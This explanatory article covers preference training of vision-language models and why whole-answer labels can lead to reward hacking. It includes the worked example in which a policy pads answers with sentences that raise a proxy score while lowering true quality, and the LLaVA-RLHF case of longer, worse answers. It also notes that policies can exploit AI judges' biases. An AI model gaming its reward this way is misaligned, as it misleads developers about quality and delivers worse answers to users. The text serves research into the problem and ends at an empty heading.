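# Reward hacking and degraded behaviour when vision-language models are trained on whole-response preferences, and the finer-grained remedies

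## How vision-language models are trained on preferences

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images or video as well as text, and writes text. People use them to describe photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and operate software from screenshots. Papers also call them multimodal large language models (MLLMs), large vision-language models (LVLMs) or large multimodal models (LMMs). Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, define the most common kind as a function that maps an image and a text to a text. In LLaVA, an open model from 2023 with a typical design, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a linear layer converts those into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

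### Supervised fine-tuning and hallucination

Before any preference training, developers put the model through supervised fine-tuning. They collect examples, each with an image, a question and a good answer, and train the model to imitate the answers by raising the probability it assigns to each next token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using about 1.2 million examples at this stage, two thirds of them with images or video, to train Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family of models.

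A fine-tuned model still hallucinates, meaning that it makes statements the image does not support. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photo of a motorcycle that nobody is riding. When asked for the rider's gender, LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with better fine-tuning data answered that the rider was a man. Suppose a model describes the same photo: "A motorcycle stands at the roadside. A woman is riding it." The first sentence is right and the second is a hallucination.

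The training data is part of the cause. LLaVA learned from about 150,000 image dialogues, while text-only models had collections of over 100 million examples. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's dialogues from captions and object positions, without access to the images, so some were wrong, and LLaVA learned to imitate the errors. Developers now use far more data, so scarcity is a weaker explanation than it was in 2023. The expectations a model picks up in training are a more lasting cause. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* refers to strong but flawed priors from supervised fine-tuning, and the Qwen team built tasks to correct them, such as counting objects in pictures where the usual number is wrong. The team also removed mathematics problems with images that a language model could solve from the text alone.

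### From two answers to a reward model

Preference training starts from the observation that people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came from text-only models. Sun and colleagues adapted it to vision-language models with LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first vision-language model trained this way.

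The fine-tuned model first produces two answers to the same image and question. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the two answers differ. A person then marks one as better, and the two answers and the mark form a preference pair. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 such judgements for about $3,000. They told the crowdworkers to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations or, if the two tied on that, the more helpful one.

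The next step is to fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score. Developers usually take the fine-tuned model itself and add a layer that outputs a single number after the last token. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid I, x) = \frac{e^{r(I,x,y_1)}}{e^{r(I,x,y_1)} + e^{r(I,x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_1) - r(I,x,y_2)\big)$$

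Here $I$ is the image, $x$ the question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ the two answers, and $r$ the score. The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(I,x,y_w) - r_\phi(I,x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

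in which $\phi$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model, $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other one, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the pairs. If the reward model puts the preferred answer two points ahead, it predicts the human choice with probability 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it puts that answer two points behind, the loss is about 2.13. Only the difference counts. Adding ten points to every answer to a given question would change nothing, so a score has no meaning apart from its comparison with other scores for the same question.

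### Maximising the score with PPO

The model in training, called the policy, now generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the objective for text. With an image added it reads

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(I,x)\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid I,x)}\big[r_\phi(I,x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid I,x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid I,x)\big)$$

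where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $\pi_\theta(y \mid I,x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is now a set of images and questions without answers. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which training started. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. In experiments on text models, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 for most runs and 0.0325 with larger reward models.

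The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only from answers that the starting model produced, and its scores are unreliable for answers that differ greatly from those. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, says the penalty is there to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

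Most early systems maximise this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO works on single tokens, so it needs a reward for each of them. The usual arrangement, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* sets it out, gives the reward model's score to the last token only and charges the penalty at every token. A second network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between what came and what the value model expected is the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of token $t$. PPO then maximises

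$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid I,x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid I,x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ the policy that generated the answer, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ an average over tokens. The ratio $\rho_t$ measures how far the update has changed the token's probability. The update raises that probability when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$, so moving the policy further on one batch does not improve the objective.

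PPO can therefore treat tokens of the same answer differently, but with a single score at the end, the differences depend heavily on the value model. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a ten-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company StepFun, sets both the discount factor and the smoothing factor to 1. A token's advantage is then all the reward still to come minus the value model's estimate. Penalties aside, this reward is the same final score at every token, so the advantages differ only because the value model's estimates do.

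### DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid I,x)\,e^{r(I,x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(I,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid I,x)} + \beta \log Z(I,x)$$

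The term $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. It is the same for both answers to a question, though, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid I,x)}$$

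Here $h_\theta(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the policy makes answer $y$ than the reference model does. The other symbols, including $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of preference pairs, keep their earlier meanings. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the other one less likely, relative to the reference model, and the step is larger where the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. DPO takes much less computation than PPO because it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and doesn't need to generate new answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or beat PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with text models of up to six billion parameters.

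Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning in text, keeps the reinforcement learning and drops the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question (64 in that paper), and each answer $i$ receives a score $r_i$. The advantage is the score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

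The token index $t$ appears only on the left side of the equation because, in the usual form of GRPO, every token of an answer receives the same advantage. If two of four answers score 1 and the other two score 0, every token in the higher-scoring answers gets +1 and every token in the others gets −1, even the tokens of a correct sentence. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists lower memory use as a practical benefit of GRPO, which needs no extra set of model weights for the value function.

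### Coarse and fine-grained feedback

Coarse feedback gives one label or score to a whole answer, while fine-grained feedback attaches labels, corrections or rewards to parts of the answer or to separate kinds of error. Feedback can be finer in three respects, which vary independently.

The unit an annotator judges can be the whole description of the motorcycle photo, a sentence, or a phrase. Any part with its own label is called a segment.

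Feedback also varies in how many kinds of error it distinguishes. A response may describe a rider who is not in the image, get a colour wrong or leave the question unanswered, and a single score merges these faults. Sun and colleagues asked crowdworkers about hallucination and helpfulness separately but trained one reward model for both, so its reward did not separate the two.

Finally, labels differ in whether they give the right answer. A cross against "A woman is riding it" only marks the sentence as wrong, while the rewrite "Nobody is riding it" also supplies the correct content. RLHF-V, the project that is the source of the usual argument against coarse feedback, is based on rewrites of this kind.

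The term "fine-grained" is ambiguous on its own because feedback can be detailed in one way and coarse in another. A checklist can separate ten kinds of error but still apply to the answer as a whole, and an annotator can mark every sentence right or wrong without naming or correcting any errors. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* uses the term for a score precise enough to separate answers of similar quality, but the score is still one number for a whole answer.

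### Reward hacking and behaviour degeneration

Training maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality people want. Reward hacking means raising that score without improving the quality, or while harming it. Sun and colleagues use the term in this broad sense, for high reward-model scores that bring no improvement in how people judge the responses.

Formal definitions of reward hacking are more precise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that, across all possible randomised policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Almost every proxy can therefore be hacked in principle, and measurement is needed to find out whether a given training run does so.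 *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy trained on the proxy as hacking if it earns less true reward than the policy it started from. This test is clearer, but it misses some hacking in the broad sense, such as when a model's answers double in length and score higher but are exactly as accurate and useful as before.

Behaviour degeneration is the resulting decline in the outputs, such as padding, blanket refusal, fixed templates or needless brevity. Bad outputs alone don't prove reward hacking, because training can go wrong in other ways. For example, Rafailov and colleagues saw a text model degenerate when they removed a weighting term from the DPO update. Establishing hacking requires comparing the proxy reward with an independent measure of quality.

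### Rewards in current use

Developers now combine rewards based on human preference with scores from other AI models and with verifiable rewards, which a program computes by comparing the model's answer with a known solution.

The Qwen team trains Qwen3-VL with two stages of reinforcement learning. The first uses about 30,000 questions whose answers can be checked by rules or code, in mathematics, coding, visual grounding (pointing to the right place in an image) and similar tasks. The second covers general tasks such as captioning and document reading, and rewards both instruction following and human preference. Rules score the answers where possible, and a large model compares the rest with a reference answer on several criteria. Language mixing and repetition are too rare in ordinary training for penalties to have much effect, so the team collected prompts that tend to provoke them and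 applied the penalties there.

StepFun's recipe also begins with checkable tasks. For pointing and grounding, the reward depends on how close the model's coordinates are to the true ones. For other visual questions, a language model checks the answer and penalises correct results that rest on faulty reasoning. Training then moves to open-ended questions, where a reward model compares each answer with one from a stronger model. Overconfident claims lower the reward, and an invented reference sets it to zero. This preference stage takes up 300 of the 1,400 training iterations.

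A small experiment supports mixing rule-based and learned rewards. *BaseReward* (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO under a rule-based reward, a learned reward model, and a hybrid that checked for an exact match first. The hybrid gave the largest gains. However, all the questions had known answers, so the result is weak evidence about open-ended description, where hallucination is hardest to check.

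Researchers disagree somewhat about how well rule-based rewards prevent reward hacking. The Qwen team counts resistance to reward hacking among their advantages, because a model can exploit ambiguities in a learned reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, object that checking only the final answer can reward lucky guesses and fabricated reasoning. Both points seem right, and StepFun tries to address the second by penalising faulty reasoning. Wang and colleagues add that if AI judges replace human raters, the policy can learn to satisfy the judges' biases instead.

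In 2026 several groups have turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A judge model scores each criterion separately, and a formula combines the scores into one reward. *V-Rubrics* (2026) attaches such criteria to about 50,000 image questions and trains an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on them, with a much larger Qwen3-VL model as judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) covers tasks that a program can only partly check. A model extracts the checkable claims from the answer without seeing the correct values, code compares the claims with those values, and a text-only judge assesses the rest. The method then combines the rewards so that minor merits cannot make up for a critical failure. Rubrics make feedback finer by separating kinds of error, but they don't necessarily judge smaller units of the response. They also depend heavily on the quality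 of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out.

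## Why one label for a whole answer can reward the wrong thing

### Three parts of a preference

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, begin their argument against coarse feedback by writing the difference between the preferred answer in a pair and the other answer as a sum of three terms:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the behaviour people prefer, such as describing only what the image shows. $Y_s$ is a shallow bias, a feature that correlates with the preferred label in the data but is unrelated to the judgement, such as heavier use of certain words. $Y_n$ is linguistic noise, the many ways of expressing the same content.

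Suppose an annotator compares two descriptions of the riderless motorcycle. The first is "The photo shows a motorcycle at the roadside. Nobody is riding it." The second is "There is a motorbike by the road, and a woman is riding it." The annotator prefers the first because it doesn't invent a rider, and that difference belongs to $Y_p$. The choice between "motorcycle" and "motorbike" is noise. The opening "The photo shows" belongs to $Y_s$ if preferred answers in this dataset happen to begin that way more often. The label counts in favour of all three equally.

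A reward model can separate what people prefer from incidental differences between answers only by seeing many pairs, and more pairs reduce noise but not bias. If a word is unrelated to quality and appears in exactly one answer of each pair, chance alone will split ten pairs 8 to 2 or more unevenly, for or against the answers containing it, about 11% of the time. That is enough to mislead a reward model. With a hundred pairs, a split of 80 to 20 or worse happens about once in a billion times. But if longer answers win 60% of comparisons, a reward model given only which answer is longer will learn to score the longer one $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ points higher, and extra pairs will only make that estimate more precise. The policy can then raise its score by writing more, whether or not the extra text is any good. This is why Yu and colleagues blame the bias term, $Y_s$, for reward hacking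 and the noise term, $Y_n$, only for the amount of data that training needs.

The decomposition organises the problem, but Yu and colleagues don't estimate the size of any term. The distinction between $Y_p$ and $Y_s$ also depends on whose preference counts. An annotator may sincerely like longer answers, in which case length is part of the human judgement, but a developer who wants fidelity to the image would still treat length as a bias.

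### Annotation ambiguity

Yu and colleagues also argue that people often cannot say which of two answers is better. Useful answers about a detailed image tend to be long, and two long answers usually have different faults. If one description invents a rider and the other gets the colour and the number of wheels wrong, neither is obviously better. Even when one answer is clearly better, it may contain errors. In their example, neither answer gives the right time on a clock, so the model cannot learn the right time from any ranking of the two.

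They say that annotators usually disagree in such cases but give no agreement rate. For text-only models, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

To find the doubtful labels, they trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic dialogue data in different random orders. They measured each pair's preference strength as the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged over the ten models. For about a quarter of the pairs this was negative, so on average the models scored the rejected answer higher, despite having trained on the opposite label. In one near-tie, a user asked for help with a running routine, and both answers were just questions about what kind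 of running or programme the user had in mind.

The team then sorted the pairs by strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the weakest fifth of the pairs did worse than guessing on held-out comparisons, and those trained on the next fifth did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels in the weakest fifth improved the results, which suggests many of those labels were wrong.

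Training loss on the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences fell quickly towards zero while loss on held-out data rose. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the reward model was learning surface patterns. This directly supports the idea that a reward model can fit $Y_s$, although the evidence comes from text dialogue and the study measured preference strength using the reward models themselves. It also means that removing ambiguous pairs would not remove shallow bias.

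### What DPO does to each token

The trouble with assigning credit shows up in the gradient of the DPO loss. For a single preference pair, let $u = \beta[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]$, so that the loss is $\ell = -\log\sigma(u)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so it drops out of the derivative of $h_\theta$, and only the policy's own log-probabilities remain:

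$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid I,x)\big]$$

Rafailov and colleagues give this gradient in the original DPO paper. The next step is to split it by token, using the fact that the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient, which is

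$$-\nabla_\theta \ell = w\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid I,x,y_{w,<t}) \;-\; \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid I,x,y_{l,<t})\Big], \qquad w = \beta\,\sigma(-u)$$

The weight $w$ is one number for the whole pair. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so $u = 0$ and $w = \beta/2$. Training then pushes every token of the preferred answer up with weight $\beta/2$ and every token of the rejected answer down with the same weight. If the rejected answer is "A motorcycle stands at the roadside. A woman is riding it.", training pushes down the true first sentence with the same weight as the false second one. It also pushes up any false sentence in the preferred answer.

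In practice the effect is milder than the formula alone would imply. If both answers open with the same words, the contributions of those words cancel exactly, because the tokens and everything before them are identical. The harm is to true content that the two answers phrase differently or put in different places. This is also why a pair that differs only in a corrected phrase gives a cleaner signal. Equal weights also don't produce equal changes in probability. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to the raw score the model gives that token is $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability, so a probability of 99% hardly changes and one of 30% changes a lot.

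The pushes also add up over many pairs, so if true statements turn up in preferred answers more often than in rejected ones, their net push is upward. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treat $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ at each token as an implicit reward for that token. They prove that rewards of this form can represent any token-level reward function, up to changes that leave the best policy the same, and report that DPO performs "some type of credit assignment" in practice. DPO can therefore tell the parts of an answer apart to some extent, but it has to infer the difference from comparisons among many answers.

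How well it does so with limited training is less clear. *Se-DPO* (2026) found that the 20% of tokens with the largest implicit rewards at earlier checkpoints only partly matched the top 20% at the end of training. In a separate run with the paper's own method, which learns a credit weight for every token, the early and final top 20% overlapped by 33.6%. If overlap means the share of tokens in common, chance would give 20%. Much of the early credit therefore went to tokens outside the final top 20%, though the final ranking is not necessarily correct.

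### How PPO can spread credit

PPO addresses this problem with its value model, which can turn a single final score into separate credit for each sentence. Suppose an answer has two sentences, each treated as one step. The first is true, the second is false, and the reward model gives the whole answer −1. The value model predicts a reward of 0 at the start and 0.5 after the true sentence. With the smoothing factor set to 0, each sentence's advantage is the change in expected reward that it caused, which is +0.5 for the true sentence and −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 for the false one.

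With the smoothing factor set to 1, as in StepFun's recipe, the true sentence gets the final score minus the initial estimate, −1 − 0 = −1, and the false one gets −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The true sentence is therefore penalised in this answer. But if the value model is right, the final scores average 0.5 across many answers that begin with that sentence, so its average credit is positive. The higher setting relies less on the value model's accuracy but produces noisier credit.

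A value model learns from the reward model's scores, so even a good one can only identify which parts of an answer raise those scores. If the reward model scores longer answers higher, the value model will learn that each extra sentence raises the expected score, and PPO will reinforce those sentences. GRPO has no value model. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) argues that GRPO's response-level reward makes it particularly hard to reduce hallucination, because the invented content is often a small part of an otherwise faithful answer.

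### A worked example: answers that grow too long

Some invented numbers show how a reward that is accurate on the training data can still mislead the policy. Suppose a true sentence is worth +1 and a false one −2. The model describes the obvious things first, so each of its first five sentences is true 80% of the time, and is worth on average

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-2) = +0.4$$

After that, the model has no clearly visible details left to describe. Later sentences are true only 40% of the time, so each is worth $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times (-2) = -0.8$ on average.

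Annotators compare answers of up to five sentences. The reward model cannot tell true sentences from false ones but can count them, and it learns correctly that each sentence adds 0.4 on average. The lengths have to vary for this to happen. If every answer had exactly five sentences, the contribution of length would cancel in every comparison and the reward model would learn nothing about it. The policy then discovers that longer answers score higher:

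| Sentences in the answer | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 3.6 | −1.2 |
| 12 | 4.8 | −3.6 |

For answers of up to five sentences, the proxy equals the true value on average, so testing it on answers like those in the training data would reveal no problem. Each sentence after the fifth raises the proxy by 0.4 and lowers the true value by 0.8. By the twelfth sentence, the proxy has risen from 2.0 to 4.8, while the true value has fallen from 2.0 to −3.6.

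The penalty for moving away from the reference model may do little to stop this. Suppose the starting model writes a twelve-sentence answer once in a thousand times. A policy that always writes such answers, but otherwise keeps the starting model's wording, has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ from the starting model. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty is about 0.35, while the proxy reward rises by 2.8. A large enough $\beta$ would prevent the change, but it would also hold back improvements of similar size.

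### The evidence for the link to hacking

The argument so far shows that whole-answer labels can cause reward hacking, but *RLHF-V* offers little evidence that they do so in vision-language models. Yu and colleagues support their claim that misplaced credit leads to reward hacking and behaviour degeneration by citing two papers on text-only models, Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant and Meta's report on Llama 2.

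The experiments by Yu and colleagues measure hallucination and helpfulness, but they do not test for reward hacking because they do not report how the proxy reward and an independent measure of quality changed during training. Fewer hallucinations after training on corrected answers could reflect less hacking, but they could also reflect clearer labels or annotators who paid closer attention to the image. Yu and colleagues attribute the advantage of their data over ranked answers to both less ambiguity and more direct feedback on the faulty segments, and their comparison does not separate the two.

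### When whole-answer labels are enough

A closely related question in reinforcement learning is how much harder it is to learn from one score for a whole sequence of actions (outcome supervision) than from a score for each action (process supervision). Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the difference in difficulty is smaller than many researchers assumed.

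In their setting an answer has $H$ steps, each with its own reward, and the learner sees only the total. The learner looks for a step-level reward function $\hat r$ whose sums best match the observed totals. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected total for a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the total that the fitted rewards predict. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

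$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled answers, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions, and $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$ the policy that produced the data. The coverage term $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is the largest ratio between how often the two policies reach a given situation and take a given action there. The error shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, even though the individual steps are never labelled.

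A reward function that overrates one sentence and underrates another can still fit the total for an answer containing both. But if the data contain the overrated sentence in many different answers, the errors cannot cancel in all of them. Jia and colleagues turn this intuition into a proof, which shows that much less data is needed than earlier analyses implied. Suppose a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take a certain action at each of ten independent steps. Earlier analyses depended on the ratio for the whole sequence, which is $2^{10} = 1024$, while theirs depends on the ratio for a single step, which is 2.

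They extend the result to preference pairs and to DPO. The bounds for preferences include an extra factor that grows as $e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 7 when $V_{\max}$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $V_{\max}$ is 5.

The theorems depend on several assumptions, and preference training on images strains most of them:

- The value of an answer is the sum of the values of its steps. This fails if a single invented rider makes the whole description worthless.
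- The true reward function is among the candidates. A reward model that cannot make out the relevant detail in the image does not meet this condition.
- People choose between answers as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.
- The data cover the situations that the trained policy will reach.
- The current state contains everything about the past that matters for what follows, and different sequences can pass through the same state.

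The last two cause the most trouble for language models. When the steps are tokens, the state is all the text written so far, so two answers that differ in their first word never share a state again. Covering every state is about as hard as covering every complete answer, and the reduction from 1024 to 2 disappears. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for token-level DPO and point to fields such as robotics, where different paths lead to the same state. Their result still refutes the general claim that whole-answer labels cannot identify good steps, but it gives no guarantee for long image descriptions.

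Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy can take on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ labelled sequences when each sequence has $H$ steps but only one overall score. The known lower bound with step-level rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The extra factor of $H$ remains even in a simple problem with two actions per step and no randomness in what follows, so it comes entirely from combining $H$ rewards into one number. For preference pairs, they prove an upper bound with the same leading dependence on $H$. Constants aside, training on twelve-step answers might need twelve times as many labelled answers with overall scores as with step-level rewards. A developer could still afford this if labels were cheap.

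Ren and Xie prove that when an answer counts as good only if every step is right, a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ labelled sequences, where $H$ is the number of steps. This is because almost all sequences fail, and the learner cannot tell from a failure which step was wrong. Twelve steps would require about 4,000 sequences, and thirty would require about a billion. Labels from an annotator who rejects any description with a single hallucination pose a similar problem. However, the bound describes the worst case, and a fine-tuned model starts far from it. If each sentence is true 80% of the time, independently of the others, about a third of five-sentence answers and 7% of twelve-sentence answers are free of errors.

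Both of these analyses concern a fixed dataset. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that can try new actions and receive new scores. Learning from outcomes alone is again efficient under suitable conditions, but the paper also constructs two-step problems in which it takes exponentially more samples than learning from step-level rewards. The paper's algorithm estimates rewards and values together. A learner that instead fits a reward model first and then uses it to guide exploration can get stuck, never collecting the data that would expose the model's errors, and in the worst case no number of samples is enough. RLHF also usually fits its reward model first, and often collects no new human labels afterwards.

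### Three causes behind the word "coarse"

Finer labels on the same answers would not fix the problem in the length example, even though that example uses a single reward for the whole answer. If annotators scored each sentence separately, a reward model that cannot tell true sentences from false ones would average those scores and again arrive at +0.4 per sentence. Whole-answer labels on answers of up to twelve sentences would fix it, because even a reward model that only counts sentences could then learn that quality peaks at five. Complaints about coarse feedback treat three separate causes as one, and each needs a different remedy.

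Poor credit assignment means that the label is right but the reward model or policy attaches it to the wrong part of the answer. If the data are varied and the judge notices every error, this mainly means that training needs more whole-answer labels, which will gradually correct the problem. It becomes a lasting bias when two features always occur together. For example, if every answer that doesn't invent a rider is also short, no number of such pairs can show whether people preferred the accuracy or the brevity. Both segment labels and a more varied set of pairs help in this case.

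In other cases the judge misses the error. An annotator may overlook a small object, and a reward model may score a plausible sentence highly without checking it against the image. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues trace the problem in vision-language models to sparse supervision and to an imbalance between the modalities, in which models favour likely-sounding language over what the image shows. Sparse supervision is a credit-assignment problem, but the imbalance is a separate problem that dividing the answer into smaller units does not fix. A judge that fails to notice there is no rider when scoring the whole description can miss this just as easily when scoring the sentence "A woman is riding it." The remedy is a judge with better access to the image. Human correction of faulty phrases, as in *RLHF-V*, addresses both problems, since a person has to find the error before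 correcting it.

The remaining cause is that the preference data do not cover the answers the policy later writes. The reward can be accurate for every answer in the dataset and still be wrong about the answers that training produces, as with the twelve-sentence descriptions. Wang, Zheng and colleagues name this as one of the two main weaknesses of reward models for text, and it forces developers to collect new preferences as the policy changes. DPO has a similar weakness when it trains on a fixed set of pairs, because those pairs come from an earlier model. Labelling the current policy's answers addresses the problem directly, even if each label covers a whole answer.

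## How models degrade when the whole answer is scored

### What happened to LLaVA-RLHF

LLaVA-RLHF, the 2023 model that brought RLHF to images, is an early case of preference training that improved one measure and damaged another. Sun and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 220,000 supervised examples, made up of 98,000 LLaVA conversations plus yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and captions from human-annotated datasets. The fine-tuned model then wrote the answers that people judged in 10,000 comparisons.

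In one sample judgement that the team showed its crowdworkers, two answers describe a crowded street. The first invents an Apple store and parked vehicles, and the second invents a man holding an umbrella. The sample judgement is that the second has fewer hallucinations, so the single label for the whole answer also counts in favour of the invented umbrella.

The reward model started from the fine-tuned model and had the same difficulty reading images. In early runs, it sometimes missed hallucinations in the policy's answers. PPO then ran for about 500 steps on about 72,000 prompts, most of them open-ended questions about images.

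The team tested the results on four benchmarks. For LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates each answer relative to one written by a text-only GPT-4, and the score mostly reflects how helpful the answer seems. MMHal-Bench, which the team built, has 96 questions chosen because the original LLaVA hallucinated on them. GPT-4 compares each answer with a human one and rates it on a scale that goes up to 6. MMBench tests general ability with multiple-choice questions, and POPE asks whether a given object is in the image. For the policy with seven billion parameters (7B), the results were:

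| Training of the 7B policy | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 | 82.7 |
| RLHF, 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 | 82.7 |
| RLHF, 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 | 82.7 |
| RLHF with the team's remedy, 13B reward model | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 | 81.5 |

Plain RLHF with the 13B reward model raised judged helpfulness by 7.1 points and lowered general ability by 3.2 points. Most of both changes came from replacing the 7B reward model with the 13B one. The hallucination score did not change, although the crowdworkers had treated hallucination as the most important criterion.

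Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to length. They say the policy learned during PPO that longer answers earned higher scores from the reward model, so it wrote more instead of hallucinating less. They had seen RLHF make answers longer, and they say that long answers from vision-language models tend to contain more hallucinations. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the unchanged POPE score, since POPE's yes/no questions don't call for longer answers. But the paper gives no response lengths, and the ablation compares benchmark scores without the reward model's own scores. The ablation shows that the model improved on one measure and declined on another, as it would under reward hacking, but doesn't show that length caused the decline.

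### A remedy that kept whole-answer labels

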